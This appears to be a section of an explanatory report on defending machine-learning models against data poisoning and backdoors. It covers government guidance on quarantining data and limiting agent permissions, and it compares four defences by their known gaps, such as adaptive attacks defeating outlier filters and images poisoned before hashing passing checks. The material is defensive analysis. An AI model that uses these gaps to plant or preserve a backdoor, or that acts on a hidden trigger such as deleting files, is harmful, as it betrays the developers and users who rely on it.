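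In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore added advice, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, to quarantine and test data before using them internally. Quarantine gives developers time to check sources and learn of attacks that others have discovered. The guidance also advises testing whether models behave as expected, but ordinary tests will miss a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain.

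Developers can also limit the damage a poisoned model can do. An agent with a backdoor for deleting files is much less dangerous if it has no permission to delete anything. In May 2026, five governments advised organisations to start AI agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary. They also warned against giving agents unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, as TechTarget's *News brief* reports. Such limits reduce the damage regardless of what caused the bad behaviour, but they can't protect a decision the model has to make, such as whether an email is spam.

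### Four defences compared

The table applies these criteria to one defence of each type. The results come from different tasks and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Cost without an attack | Protection shown | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified: partition vote of 16 models on ImageNet64 (Wang and Feizi) | Accuracy falls from 52.5% to 18.3%; classification takes six to eight times as long | Proof against at most 8 changes, fewer when the vote is close | 128 poisoned images give 83.5% attack success |
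| Regularisation: strongest slope penalty on CIFAR images (Granziol) | Accuracy is 75.2%, against 80.9% with the weakest penalty tested | Attack success of 6.6% after 90 passes over the data | Attack success of 70.7% after 450 passes |
| Filtering: five outlier filters on spam (Koh and colleagues) | 5% of the training examples discarded | Stopped older attacks that ignored the filters | 3% poison raises the error from 3% to 24% |
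| Provenance: hash checks on Conceptual Captions (Carlini and colleagues) | 1.1 million of 3.3 million images remain | Detects any image replaced after hashing | Images poisoned before hashing pass the check |

The partition vote passes the adaptive-attack test but fails the equal-accuracy test by a wide margin on ImageNet64, so it isn't evidence that the weakness is method-specific there. It is also a poor trade of accuracy for protection on this task, because it protects against only eight changes, far fewer than a web attacker could make. The same defence does much better on handwritten digits, so a defence needs a separate score for each task. On both tasks, the score would have to include accuracy on rare groups.

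The slope penalty reduces accuracy and its effect depends on the length of training, so it is not a fix for a setup-specific weakness. Most of the protection came from learning less, so it doesn't reveal a method-specific weakness either. An adaptive attack might do more damage. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights, a different kind of regularisation, generally made their attacks more damaging when the defender used the L2 filter. The model became less able to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, and it made more errors on clean data.

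The adaptive attacks defeated all five outlier filters, which had seemed to work while keeping most of the data. The filters' earlier success therefore doesn't show that developers can remove the weakness without discarding much data. Newer filters such as ABCS also have to be tested against adaptive attacks, and Draganov and colleagues' poison for language models suggests that passing will be hard.

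Hash checks leave the learner as vulnerable as before, so they provide no evidence about whether that vulnerability is inherent or removable. They should be judged by how many poisoned examples still reach the training set and how much good data is lost. If users run them, hash checks fully stop an attacker who buys a lapsed website after the maintainer has hashed its images, but they do nothing against one who publishes poisoned images before the collection is made. A developer who relies on hashes therefore still needs a way to decide which sources to trust.
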